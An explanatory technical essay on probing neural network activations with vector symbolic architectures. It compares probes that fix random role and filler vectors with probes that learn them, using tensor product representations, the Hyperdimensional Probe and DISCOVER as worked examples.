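# Fixed random or learned role and filler vectors in vector symbolic probes of neural networks

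## What a probe of role–filler structure fits, and what it can hold fixed

A neural network turns each input into vectors of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. Researchers train probes to find out what these vectors encode. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) defines a probe as a classifier or regressor that takes a network's internal activations as input and learns to predict a feature of interest. The feature can be as simple as a word's part of speech, or it can be structural, such as which word is the subject of a sentence or which letter comes third in a list.

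A probe for structure needs a way to represent a structure as a vector. Vector symbolic architectures (VSAs) are a family of methods for doing this, using one set of vectors for positions and another for the items that occupy them. Researchers have either drawn these vectors at random and frozen them or trained them along with the rest of the probe, and they give different reasons for trusting the result.

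### Why adding up word vectors is not enough

If a network gave every word a vector and represented a sentence by the sum of those vectors, the representation would lose word order. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with "cats chase dogs", which would get the same vector as "dogs chase cats". Likewise, 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 would get the same vector. A sum also loses grouping. In an example from *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021), a sum representing that a goes with b and b goes with c could equally represent that a goes with c and b stands alone.

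One way to distinguish sentences that use the same words in different positions is to give every combination of word and position its own vector, such as one for cats-as-subject and another for cats-as-object. But 1,000 words and 20 positions would need 20,000 vectors, and knowing the vector for cats-as-subject doesn't help find the one for cats-as-object. VSAs instead split each combination into a role, which is a position or function in the structure (such as "subject"), and a filler, which is the item that occupies it (such as "cats"). The same words and positions then need 1,020 vectors and a rule for combining them.

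The rule has two steps. Binding combines a role vector and a filler vector into one code for the pair, and summation adds the codes for all the pairs. Unbinding recovers a filler from the sum, given its role. The codebook is the table of role and filler vectors.

### Two ways to bind

The oldest VSA binds with the outer product. If f is the filler vector and r the role vector, then f ⊗ r is a table of numbers whose entry in row i and column j is fᵢ × rⱼ. The sum of these tables is a tensor product representation (TPR), which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. A small case can be worked by hand. Take the list Q, M, Z, with two numbers for each filler and three for each role:

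| Pair | Filler vector | Role vector | Outer product: top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q, first | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| M, second | (0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Z, third | (1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Sum | | | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 1) |

The reversed list Z, M, Q gives a different code, with rows (1, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0), although the filler vectors alone add up to (2, 2) in either order.

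To recover the second letter, we multiply the summed table by an unbinding vector u, whose dot product is 1 with the role vector for "second" and 0 with the other two role vectors. Here u = (0, 1, −1), which gives 1 − 1 = 0 from the top row and 2 − 1 = 1 from the bottom row. The result, (0, 1), is exactly the vector for M. The unbinding vectors (1, −1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) recover Q and Z in the same way. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) notes that unbinding vectors always exist when the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

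Multiplying by the role vector itself is a shortcut that is exact only if the role vectors are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Multiplying by (1, 1, 0) gives (2, 3), which points closer to Z than to M, so the shortcut gives the wrong letter.

The other common choice is elementwise multiplication of vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1. Entry i of the bound code r ⊙ f is rᵢ × fᵢ. Since any such vector multiplied by itself gives all ones, multiplying by r a second time undoes the binding. In practice these are hypervectors, with hundreds or thousands of entries. Eight will do for the same list:

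| Role | Role vector | Filler | Filler vector | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | + + + + − − − − | Q | + + − + − + + − | + + − + + − − + |
| second | + + − − + + − − | M | − + + + + − + − | − + − − + − − + |
| third | + − + − + − + − | Z | + − + + + + − − | + + + − + − − + |

The products sum to (1, 3, −1, −1, 3, −3, −3, 3). Multiplying by the vector for "second" gives (1, 3, 1, 1, 3, −3, 3, −3). This differs from M, and even has the wrong sign in its first entry, because the codes for Q and Z are still in there as noise. A clean-up step then compares the noisy vector with every filler in the codebook. The dot product is 16 with M, 4 with Q and 0 with Z, so the clean-up step selects M by a wide margin.

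The elementwise product is the diagonal of the outer product, as Kleyko and colleagues point out, so it keeps only part of what the TPR stores. For two vectors of 4,096 entries, the outer product has nearly 17 million entries, while the elementwise product has 4,096. TPR users limit this growth by keeping their vectors short. In one experiment, Zhang and McCoy used 128 numbers for a filler and 4 for a role. Qiu (2023), in *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing*, identifies the TPR as the most compressed representation that still unbinds without error, so anything smaller introduces some noise.

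The difference between the two operations has a limited effect on probing because, according to McCoy and colleagues, every major VSA is a special case of a TPR followed by a linear transformation. A TPR-based probe can therefore fit a network that uses any of them, so its success does not show which one the network uses.

### From structure to activations, and back

Probes of this kind run in one of two directions. A reconstruction probe receives the structure and tries to reproduce the activations. Its equation is

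h ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where h is the activation vector, W is a matrix that turns the summed table into a vector of the right size, and b is a constant vector. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, introduced the method, without the explicit b. Training minimizes the squared distance between the two sides. Because W is linear, the right-hand side is just b plus one vector, W(fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ), for each pair in the input. Call this the pair vector. It is the probe's answer to the question of where in activation space "doctor as subject" lives.

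Researchers can grade a reconstruction by the share of the variation in h that it captures (R²) or by substitution accuracy, which is how often the network's output is still right when the reconstruction replaces h. The two measures can differ. On small recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists, Zhang and McCoy report an average R² of 0.94 and a substitution accuracy of 99.97%, so the networks' outputs hardly depended on the roughly 6% of the variation that the reconstructions missed.

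A reading probe starts from the activations. In one form, a trained map M produces a whole code,

M(h) ≈ Σ rᵢ ⊙ fᵢ

and the researcher then unbinds it and cleans up the result, as Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, do with large language models. In the other form the probe scores one pair at a time:

score(r, f) = r · M(h) · f

Here M(h) is a table, and a high score means that filler f occupies role r. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) use this form in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* to probe a network that plays the board game Othello, with squares as roles and piece colors as fillers. If M is linear, the score equals the dot product of h with a single vector that depends only on r and f, so this probe also assigns a pair vector to every pair. These vectors are all built from shared parts, whereas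 an ordinary linear probe can fit each one separately.

Zhang and McCoy turned trained reconstruction probes into reading probes without further training. They subtracted b from the activations, applied the pseudo-inverse of W (the closest equivalent of an inverse for a non-square matrix) to estimate the table, unbound one role, and compared the result with each filler vector. These probes largely matched the accuracy of linear probes trained for the same task.

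A reconstruction probe faces a harder test than a reading probe because it has to account for the whole vector h, whereas a reading probe may succeed by using a small part of it. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) cites cases in which a classifier could extract information from a network that failed to use it. But a reconstruction probe can fit well even when its roles make distinctions that the network does not. Suppose a network records only how far each letter is from the left end of a list. A probe whose roles record the distance from both ends will fit that network perfectly, since training can remove the extra distinctions. McCoy and colleagues accept that a close fit therefore shows that the probe captures what is in the network, but not that the network contains everything in the probe.

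### What the researcher fixes and what training supplies

Three parts of such a probe can be fixed or learned: the role and filler vectors, the map between codes and activations, and the role scheme, which is the rule that assigns a role to each filler. Discussions of "fixed" and "learned" probes tend to run these together, and published probes mix them:

| Probe | Role and filler vectors | Map | Role scheme |
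|---|---|---|---|
| Bronzini and colleagues | random, frozen | trained, nonlinear | researcher's choice |
| Lee and colleagues | learned | trained, linear | researcher's choice |
| McCoy and colleagues (2018), digit lists | learned | trained, linear | researcher's choice |
| McCoy and colleagues (2018), sentences | roles learned; fillers frozen under a trained linear layer | trained, linear | researcher's choice |
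| Soulos and colleagues | learned | trained, linear | learned |

The role scheme is a choice, though this is easy to overlook because the scheme usually looks like part of the data. In the list Q, M, Z, the role of Q could be "first", "third from last", both at once, or "the letter before M". The choice has large effects. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues studied a recurrent network that read lists of digits from left to right and reproduced them. They trained a separate probe for each scheme, and every probe learned its vectors. Substitution accuracy was above 0.99 when roles counted from both ends, 0.87 when they counted from the left, and 0.11 when they counted from the right. The left-counting and right-counting probes had the same number of role vectors, so learning the vectors did not make up for a scheme that suited the network badly.

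Soulos and colleagues learned the role scheme through training as well. Their probe contains a small recurrent network that assigns each input word a role from 50 learned role vectors. They applied it to a network trained on SCAN, an artificial task that turns commands such as "jump opposite left" into sequences of actions. No hand-written scheme got past 44% substitution accuracy. The learned scheme reached 94.8% when it could blend several roles for one word, and 92.4% when each word had to take a single role and the researchers retrained the probe on those labels. But the learned scheme is less clearly a hypothesis stated in advance, because the researchers had to work out afterwards what the 50 roles meant.

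The map matters as much as the vectors, and a probe with frozen vectors can still be large and flexible. Bronzini and colleagues, for example, train a map with 55 to 71 million parameters. It can also be hard to separate the vectors from the map. When McCoy and colleagues turned from digits to sentences in 2018, their probe did poorly at learning word vectors from scratch, so they froze the word vectors that each sentence model already used and trained a linear layer on top. The fillers in that probe's codebook are fixed, but the vectors that reach the binding step are partly learned.

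Disputes over whether to fix or learn the role and filler vectors usually assume a trade-off. On this view, frozen random vectors hold the probe to the structure the researcher specified but fit worse, while learned vectors fit better but may introduce structure that the network does not have. Testing this claim requires examining the map and the role scheme as well as the codebook. If the map can compensate for any change in the vectors, freezing them neither worsens the fit nor constrains the probe. If the role scheme is wrong for the network, a poor fit is not evidence against either kind of vector.

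## The case for fixing random codebooks

The main reason to freeze a random codebook is that nothing in it can come from training. The researcher draws the vectors and writes down the code for "peso goes with Mexico" before looking at any activations, so training can change only the map between activations and codes.

Fixing the codebook keeps failures visible because the codes cannot move toward whatever is easy to predict. Suppose a network's activations do not distinguish two words that are equally likely to fill a position. A map trained on squared error does best by outputting the midpoint of their codes. If the codes are perpendicular, this output has a cosine of about 0.71 with each of them, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. If the codes were trained along with the map, they could drift together until the cosine reached 1, and in the extreme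 case every vector in the codebook could become the same.

A frozen codebook also makes results easier to compare. Bronzini and colleagues probed six language models with activation vectors of 1,024 to 5,120 entries, using 4,096-entry codes for all six. Cosines of 0.87 for one model and 0.89 for another therefore measure closeness to the same targets. Codebooks learned separately for each model or layer would have different coordinates, and researchers would have to align them before comparing results.

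Adding a symbol only requires drawing one more vector. Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025), in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations*, count this as an advantage over ordinary linear probes because it lets researchers add functions without retraining the probe. That seems to overstate the advantage, since the probe has not learned to produce the new vector. Bronzini and colleagues concede that their probe cannot extract a concept absent from its training data.

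### How much noise to expect

With random vectors, the researcher can also work out in advance how large a false match will be. Take two vectors of 4,096 entries, each entry +1 or −1 with equal chance. Their cosine is the average of 4,096 products, and each product is again +1 or −1 with equal chance. The average has mean 0 and standard deviation

1/√4,096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

Bronzini and colleagues report 0 ± 0.02 for the codebook they drew, which agrees.

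A single chance match during clean-up is enough to cause an error, though, and Bronzini and colleagues' codebook holds 2,996 concepts. The largest of 2,996 chance cosines is typically about 3.5 standard deviations above zero, or between 0.05 and 0.06. Their threshold for detecting a concept is a cosine of 0.1, or 6.4 standard deviations. Random noise would exceed that threshold for at least one concept about once in four million queries.

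A correct match has a much higher cosine. To encode two pairs, Bronzini and colleagues add the two products and keep only the sign of each entry. The products agree in half of the entries, so the sign there matches both. They cancel in the other half, where the sign chosen to break the tie matches each product half the time. The code therefore matches each product in three quarters of its entries, giving a cosine of 0.5. Unbinding a perfect code with "Mexico" gives a cosine of 0.5 for "peso" and usually no more than 0.06 for anything else, so a concept's cosine could lose most of its value and still be detectable.

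Codebooks could be much larger. At most 4,096 vectors can be exactly perpendicular in 4,096 dimensions, but Dhanraj and Eliasmith point out that the number of nearly perpendicular vectors grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

This calculation doesn't apply to a learned codebook, because training may have pushed some of its vectors together. The researcher has to measure the false matches after training. Even for a random codebook, the calculation covers only accidental matches between unrelated vectors. A trained map can also output part of a real code where none belongs, and 1/64 doesn't predict how often that happens.

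### The Hyperdimensional Probe

The probe that Bronzini and colleagues built is the fullest test of frozen random codes on large language models. Their material is 114,099 analogies of the form "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso", which they assembled from two published collections of word analogies and a set of arithmetic ones. Variations such as swapping the words within each pair brought the training set to 395,944 texts. Every distinct word or number in the corpus has one random vector, and the code for a text is

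sign(Denmark ⊙ krone + Mexico ⊙ peso)

Here the country is the role and the currency is the filler, but only in a loose sense, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. "Peso : Mexico" has the same code as "Mexico : peso", and swapping the two halves of the analogy doesn't change the code either. The code records which words belong together, but not which word is the key or which pair is the example.

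The language model receives each text without its last word, so its activations come from "Denmark : krone = Mexico :", but the code that the map must reproduce includes "peso".

Bronzini and colleagues take the final token's activations from the middle layer to the last, which gives 33 vectors of 5,120 entries for the model OLMo-2. They sort these into five groups of similar vectors, average each group and add the five averages to get one vector of the same size. They expect this to lose little because neighboring layers are highly correlated. The compression reduces the map for OLMo-2 from 742 million parameters to 71 million. It also means they don't have to search for the best layer, but they can't tell which layer a successful result came from.

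The map is a three-layer neural network. On test texts, its outputs had an average cosine of 0.86 to 0.89 with the correct codes, and 92% to 94% of the entries had the right sign. These cosines are best compared with a baseline of 0.50 rather than 0, because randomly permuted activations still gave a cosine of 0.50 and 75% correct signs. Bronzini and colleagues observe that the outputs in this case collapsed to nearly the same negative value everywhere. A constant output of −1 would score exactly 0.50 and 75% if three quarters of the target entries were −1, as they would be if the sign step turned every tie into −1.

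For the main experiment, they reworded the analogies as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to" and applied the trained map to the activations at the final "to". They then unbound the output and checked whether the top concept was the missing word. For comparison, they recorded the model's most likely next word and the result of the logit lens, which applies a model's output matrix to its intermediate layers to see which words score highest there.

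| Model | Parameters | Target is the model's top next word | Logit lens finds target | Probe finds target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 27% | 30% | 69% |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 37% | 41% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 35% | 47% | 89% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 52% | 59% | 89% |
| OLMo-2 | 32 billion | 53% | 71% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 8% | 77% | 87% |
| Average | | 35% | 54% | 83% |

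The probe did far better than the models' own outputs. Llama 4 Scout's 8% is partly due to formatting, because the model usually predicted a space and the target was often among its next few choices. But in about half of the prompts the target was not in its top five, and in 70% of those the probe still extracted both the target and its key. Bronzini and colleagues take Scout's strong probing results to suggest that its final state encodes the target but the model often fails to output it.

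On Llama 3.1, the probe normally finds 89% of targets. In two controls, it found 8.0% when given randomly permuted activations and 9.9% when its output was unbound with concepts unrelated to the prompt. The paper concludes that the probe decodes information from the model and does not produce meaningful output under arbitrary conditions.

### Whether the map could supply the answer

Bronzini and colleagues also argue that their design lessens a general problem with supervised probes. An ordinary supervised probe learns to predict the features of interest directly, so it is hard to distinguish what the probe decoded from what it learned itself. The map in their design instead learns to reach a "controlled proxy space".

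It is hard to see why fixing the codebook would make a difference. Anyone with the codebook can convert a set of word pairs into its code and back, so predicting the code amounts to predicting the pairs in a different notation. Bronzini and colleagues say the task can be seen as classification with 4,096 yes-or-no labels, and the labels of any ordinary classifier are fixed too.

Suppose the activations encode only that the word is "Mexico" and that the analogy is about currencies. During training, the map could learn to output Mexico ⊙ peso whenever it detects both. Unbinding with "Mexico" would then give "peso" even if the model did not encode that the peso is Mexico's currency. Freezing the codebook does not prevent this, because the map only has to learn to output a vector that stays fixed during training.

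This does not require an especially powerful map. A linear map can send any set of linearly independent inputs to any outputs. With inputs of 4,096 entries, it can store up to 4,096 arbitrary associations, which is more than the number of concepts in the codebook. The map in the Hyperdimensional Probe is nonlinear and much larger, and it was trained on many examples of the pairs. Each text contains four concepts, so a concept appears in about 150 of the original texts on average. A random split of those texts into training and test sets leaves nearly every pair in the training set.

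The reworded analogies do not change this. They show that the map still works when the activations come from a different sentence and a different final word, but they use the same pairs the map was trained on. Bronzini and colleagues do not withhold pairs from training in any of their analyses.

The controls cannot settle the matter either. Permuting the activations destroys the record of "Mexico" along with any record of "peso", so a lookup would fail too. And unbinding with an unrelated word will not bring out "peso", however it got into the code. (Neither test is a control task in the usual sense, which would involve retraining the probe on arbitrary labels.)

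| Test on Llama 3.1 | Targets found | Expected if the model supplies "peso" | Expected if the map supplies "peso" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded analogies | 89% | high | high |
| Permuted activations | 8.0% | low | low |
| Unbinding with unrelated concepts | 9.9% | low | low |
| Pairs withheld from training | not run | possibly high | low |

Random noise would produce almost no detections, so the 8.0% presumably comes from regularities in the map's output or from the way Bronzini and colleagues score it, neither of which the noise calculation covers.

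The scoring does make some use of the answer. The researchers try unbinding with the words in the prompt and combinations of them, then pick the best candidate by comparing the results with the prompt's words and with the target. This wouldn't be possible on a new prompt with an unknown answer. The effect on the headline figure is probably modest, though, because on average 76% of cases yielded the target together with its own key, and always unbinding with the key should find most of those as well.

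There is direct evidence of some memorization. A few words belong to several pairs: "Australia" goes with "Canberra", "English" and "Australian". In about 2% of cases, the probe returned a word that was paired with the key in a different kind of analogy. Bronzini and colleagues call this an artifact of memorized associations and regard it as small. But 2% is a minimum, because memorized answers that were right for the prompt counted as successes, and this kind of error cannot occur for a word that appears in only one pair.

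The logit lens gives a rough estimate of the model's own contribution, because it has no trained map that could have learned the pairs from the corpus. It found the target in 54% of cases on average, against 83% for the probe. The true share could be higher, because the logit lens detects only what a model stores in a form close to its output vocabulary. It could also be somewhat lower, because the search covered many layers and counted partial words such as "pes" for "peso". The gap between the methods is 39 percentage points for GPT-2, the smallest model, and 10 for Llama 4 Scout. This is roughly the pattern expected if the map supplied pairs that weaker models lack, but it could also arise if the probe is more sensitive than the logit lens.

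The probe's failures are just as ambiguous. For Llama 4 Scout and OLMo-2, it extracted nothing from about 90% of arithmetic analogies such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", compared with 5% of factual analogies. Bronzini and colleagues suggest this is because arithmetic rarely appears in this form in the models' training data. The failures count in favor of the probe, because a map that could memorize everything should have memorized these pairs too. But arithmetic makes up only 6% of the corpus, and a given pair of numbers may have appeared too rarely for the map to learn it.

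A second experiment is less open to the lookup objection, because the map only had to produce words that were in its input. Bronzini and colleagues trained new maps on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with codes that simply add up the vectors for the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the text so far. The fit was much looser than in the first experiment, with a cosine of 0.53 for Llama 3.1, compared with 0.24 when the activations were permuted. When Llama answered wrongly, the concepts the probe extracted after the answer were 8% less similar to the question than those it extracted before. As they suggest, this may well be because the model lost track of the question. But these codes contain no binding, so the experiment offers no evidence about roles and fillers.

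Bronzini and colleagues say in their limitations section that they could not measure how well their precautions worked. The high retrieval rates show that the activations contain enough information for a large trained map to produce the answer. For "Mexico : peso", the activations could contain the answer itself or only the question.

### One kind of code, two encoders

Dhanraj and Eliasmith use fixed codes for a practical purpose, to improve a language model's arithmetic. Their encoder, which is the map in this case, turns the activations of Llama 3.1 8B into a code for the problem. An ordinary program reads the code and computes the answer, and a decoder puts the answer back into the activations. For "What is 842 mod 910?" the code is

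first ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 4 + ones ⊛ 2) + second ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 9 + tens ⊛ 1 + ones ⊛ 0) + problem type ⊛ modulo

The symbol ⊛ stands for circular convolution, another way to bind two vectors into one of the same length. The researchers set the codebook vectors before training the encoder. They start from random vectors but also describe building some by rule, so a fixed codebook can have structure. For example, the vector for 3 is three copies of the vector for 1 bound together.

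Because the role vectors are fixed, the code is linear in the digit vectors, so a linear encoder can produce it if the model stores each digit separately. In the Hyperdimensional Probe, both of the bound vectors vary from text to text. To produce the code for a pair it had never seen, a map would have to extract two words from the activations and multiply their vectors, which a linear map cannot do in general.

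With 10,000 training examples, the linear encoder got 0.5% of the ones digits wrong, 1.2% of the tens and 0.6% of the hundreds when reading from the final token at layer 17. Dhanraj and Eliasmith argue that a linear map can only rearrange information that is already there, so the model must keep the two numbers and the operation at least partly separate.

This is a fair conclusion for arithmetic problems, since the code contains nothing beyond what the prompt states. There are also a million possible pairs of three-digit numbers, far too many to memorize from 10,000 examples. But the argument doesn't apply to analogies. A linear map can separate "Mexico" from "Japan" only if the activations already do, but it can then learn to attach "peso" to one and "yen" to the other even if the activations don't encode that link.

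The same system shows that a map's errors can be far from random noise. Dhanraj and Eliasmith left division out of the training set and then gave the encoder a division problem. The operation vector they unbound from the output had a dot product of 0.57 with the code for modulo, the closest match, and 0.25 with the code for multiplication, whereas random vectors would have dot products near 0. They therefore ignored any match below 0.8, a threshold well above what chance would require.

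Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2026), in *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding*, compared the linear encoder with a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. Average accuracy was 53.6% with the linear encoder and 93.1% with the transformer. Dhanraj (2025), in *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models*, describes the comparison in detail. Both versions used the same decoder design and the same programs for computing answers. Accuracy was measured on final answers, so it also depends on how well the decoder gets the result back into the model. On modulo problems, for example, the transformer encoder read over 99% of the digits correctly, but the system answered only 87% of the questions correctly. Without the encoder, programs and decoder, the language model got 30.7% right.

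The errors in reading digits are a better measure of the encoders:

| Encoder | Trainable parameters | What it reads | Digits wrong, out of 3 | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 8.4 million | last token, layer 17 | 0.59 | 53.6% |
| Transformer | 9.4 million | all tokens, layer 2 | 0.032 | 93.1% |

One encoder gets about 20% of digits wrong and the other 1%, though both use the same kind of fixed code and have nearly the same number of parameters. Parameter count is evidently a poor measure of how much a map can do.

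The comparison does not isolate the effect of nonlinearity, because the transformer also reads more tokens, and from a much earlier layer. Training data also matters. Both encoders here had 1,000 examples and questions in several wordings, while the linear encoder with an error rate under 2% had ten times as many examples and more uniform questions. Dhanraj found that the linear encoder overfitted far less with the larger set.

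The transformer encoder is clearly better for improving arithmetic, but its result is weaker evidence about the language model than the linear encoder's. At layer 2, the activations at each token are still close to the words of the prompt, so an encoder that sees all of them can itself compute which number comes first and which operation to perform. When a linear encoder recovers the same code from a single vector at layer 17, the language model must already have combined that information in that vector.

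## The case for learning role and filler vectors

If a network stores role–filler pairs, it does so along its own directions, and nothing in its training pulls those directions toward vectors that a researcher drew at random. A probe that learns its role and filler vectors can move them toward the network's directions.

This matters most when symbols are related. In a random codebook, all the vectors are about equally unlike one another, so the code for Monday is no closer to the code for Tuesday than to the code for "doctor". Trained networks often arrange related items in a pattern. Lee and colleagues list several cases from other research, including one in which the days of the week lie on a circle. In another, a small network trained on multiplication arranges the digits as a pentagonal prism, which reflects whether each digit is odd or even and its remainder after division by 5. Roles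 may be related too. For example, the vectors for "subject of the first clause" and "subject of the second clause" could easily point in mostly the same direction.

A frozen codebook can miss such a pattern. Suppose a network represents a certain letter as (2, 0) when it comes first, (1, 1) when it comes second and (0, 2) when it comes third, so that "second" lies halfway between its neighbors. A researcher freezes the role vectors at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A linear map that gets the first two positions right must then send the third to (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1), far from (0, 2). The probe fits badly even though the network has the kind of structure the probe was built to find. Learned role vectors could instead be (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), which allow a perfect fit.

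Longer frozen vectors would also have solved the problem, since a linear map can send three linearly independent vectors to any three targets. But when the frozen vectors are short, the researcher can't tell whether they caused a poor fit.

### Tensor product decomposition networks

In 2018, McCoy and colleagues called their probe a tensor product decomposition network. The digit-list results described earlier came from applying it to a network that read from left to right.

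Another network in the same study combined digits along the branches of a tree. Only roles that gave each digit's place in the tree fitted it well. A third network read lists in both directions, and none of the six schemes fitted it well, even with learned vectors. That network reproduced only 83% of lists correctly, so it may not have learned a consistent code.

The results were weaker for four models that turn English sentences into vectors. The researchers trained classifiers on the original sentence vectors, then checked how often each classifier gave the same answer on the probe's reconstructions. On three of the four tasks, a probe that gave every word the same role did about as well as any other. On the fourth, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, tree roles raised agreement from 49% to 67% for one tree-based model and from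 58% to 76% for another. For the Skip-thought model, agreement on this task was 36% or 37% under every scheme, barely better than guessing among three answers.

McCoy and colleagues suggested that these models stored a bag of words plus some incomplete structure, but said that an untested role scheme might have done better. The probes of these models also had to use each model's own word vectors, so learning a whole codebook from scratch does not always work.

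### DISCOVER on lists of letters

By 2026 the method had been renamed DISCOVER and had a much wider range of targets. McCoy and colleagues train the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix W and the constant b together. They use the network's outputs only after training, in the substitution test, which counts a reconstruction as a success only if the network produces the entire correct output from it.

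The matrix W keeps superficial differences from counting against the probe. Without it, each entry of the network's vector would have to match a particular entry of the code, even though two representations can have the same structure in different coordinates. McCoy and colleagues compare this to measuring height in meters or in feet.

They first tested DISCOVER on small networks that handled lists of one to six letters. The networks copied the list, reversed it, or interleaved it by taking letters alternately from the start and the end. There were four designs: a simple feedforward network, a recurrent network, a transformer, and a "bottleneck" transformer whose output stage could see only one vector, which therefore had to hold the whole list. McCoy and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of task and design, and fitted five probes to each network, one for every role scheme:

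| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | Roles needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | first | second | third | 6 |
| From the right | third from last | second from last | last | 6 |
| From both ends | first, and third from last | second, and second from last | third, and last | 21 |
| Neighbors | between the start and M | between Q and Z | between M and the end | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | 1 |

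Roles based on counting positions from both ends fit best overall. Their average substitution accuracy was above 0.99 for 11 of the 12 combinations and 0.973 for the other, the bottleneck transformer that reversed lists. Counting from the left generally worked better for copying, and counting from the right for reversing. Neither was enough for most of the interleaving networks, as expected, since interleaving works from both ends at once.

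In these probes each filler vector and each role vector had 20 numbers, so the summed table had 400 entries, which W reduced to 64, the size of the network's own vector. There were 26 letters and 21 two-sided roles, so neither set of vectors could be linearly independent, and training determined which vectors overlapped.

### DISCOVER on language models

A language model produces a vector for every token at every layer, so it is less obvious where to look for the structure of a sentence. McCoy and colleagues began with the period that ends the sentence or list. They took its vector at five layers in each of seven models (Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1) and trained a separate transformer to reproduce the preceding text from that vector alone. They then gave this decoder DISCOVER's reconstruction of the vector.

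The decoder recovered every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet", from the reconstruction, as it had from the real vectors. It recovered lists of three to five nouns about as well from the reconstruction as from the original. With more complicated sentences, the decoder often did better on the reconstruction, and roles based on a word's position from both ends clearly beat roles based on grammar. They still did when new decoders were trained to output the sentence's parse tree, which suggests that the period mainly stores word order.

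A newly trained decoder can extract this information from the period, but the language model may not use it. The next experiment therefore put the reconstructions back into a language model. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, six kinds of problem: arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in a different tense, or as questions. They trained a probe for each of 25 layers and used the probes' reconstructions to replace the model's vectors for every part of the input that varied between problems. GPT-OSS then answered from these reconstructions.

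The role scheme that performed best on all six tasks assumed that each token's vector holds that token and all the tokens before it. Each role combined the position of the stored word with the position of the token storing it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" would contain "spy" in the role "subject noun, as stored at the verb". The average gap between GPT-OSS's accuracy with its own vectors and with the replacements was largest on arithmetic, at 2.36 percentage points.

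Arithmetic may have come last because a reconstruction is a sum with one term for each number. It has no term for the product of two numbers, which the model might work out before it starts to answer. The accuracies also measure only whether GPT-OSS answered correctly, not whether it gave the same answer as before. On syllogisms the model got only 76% right with its own vectors, so the replacements could match that figure while changing some individual answers.

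The argument for learning the codebook is strongest in this experiment, because the Python task needed 3,771 roles and each role vector had only 50 numbers. Random vectors of that length have chance cosines of about 1/√50, or 0.14, compared with 0.016 for the 4,096-entry codes in the Hyperdimensional Probe. Thousands of frozen roles would overlap by chance, and a linear map could not remove all of these overlaps. Training can at least make the role vectors overlap where the network's own roles do.

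### Whether the probe is too flexible

McCoy and colleagues argue that once the researcher has chosen a role scheme, the form of the probe restricts what it can fit, even if it learns its vectors and its map. Each role-filler pair must contribute the same vector in every list where it occurs. For example, if roles count from the left, replacing Q with V in first place must change the activations by the same vector whatever follows. This restriction applies even though the probe has many parameters. On GPT-OSS, W alone has 5,000 × 2,880 = 14.4 million entries per layer.

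The number of trainable parameters also doesn't seem to explain which schemes succeed. Neighbor roles gave a worse fit than two-sided roles on all 12 combinations of task and design, even though they need 729 role vectors and two-sided roles need only 21. As in 2018, the two one-sided schemes often scored very differently with the same number of roles.

McCoy and colleagues point out that neighbor roles don't always determine the list. For instance, A, A, B, A, A, A and A, A, A, B, A, A contain the same letters between the same neighbors. But their experiments on language models included a comparison that avoids this problem. In lists of nouns with no repeats, knowing which word precedes each word is enough to reconstruct the list. The scheme that used the preceding word as the role had 301 roles and still fitted much worse than the two-sided scheme, which had 12.

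Bag-of-words roles serve as the null hypothesis, since they record which letters are present but not their order. They failed on copying, reversing and interleaving, but worked reasonably well for all four designs when the networks were trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the input order is irrelevant.

The sorting results are less helpful to the defense in another respect. For two of the four designs, the scheme that fitted best was the one with 729 neighbor roles, although a letter's neighbors have no bearing on the sorted list. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these networks may keep some information about context. It is also possible that a large set of roles absorbs irregularities that have nothing to do with roles. And in five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, the winning scheme had more roles than any of its rivals. (On the Python task, however, a version with 99 task-specific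 roles slightly outperformed a word-order scheme with 1,329.)

On balance the defense is good, but it supports only the choice of role scheme. McCoy and colleagues compare learned codebooks only with other learned codebooks. A probe with frozen vectors could pass or fail the same tests, and without that comparison it is hard to say how much of the fit depends on learning the vectors.

### Editing one part of a structure

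Pair vectors make it possible to edit an activation. To change the third letter of a list from Z to U, the researcher subtracts one pair vector and adds another:

edited h = h − W(Z ⊗ third) + W(U ⊗ third)

The constant b does not appear, because it is the same before and after.

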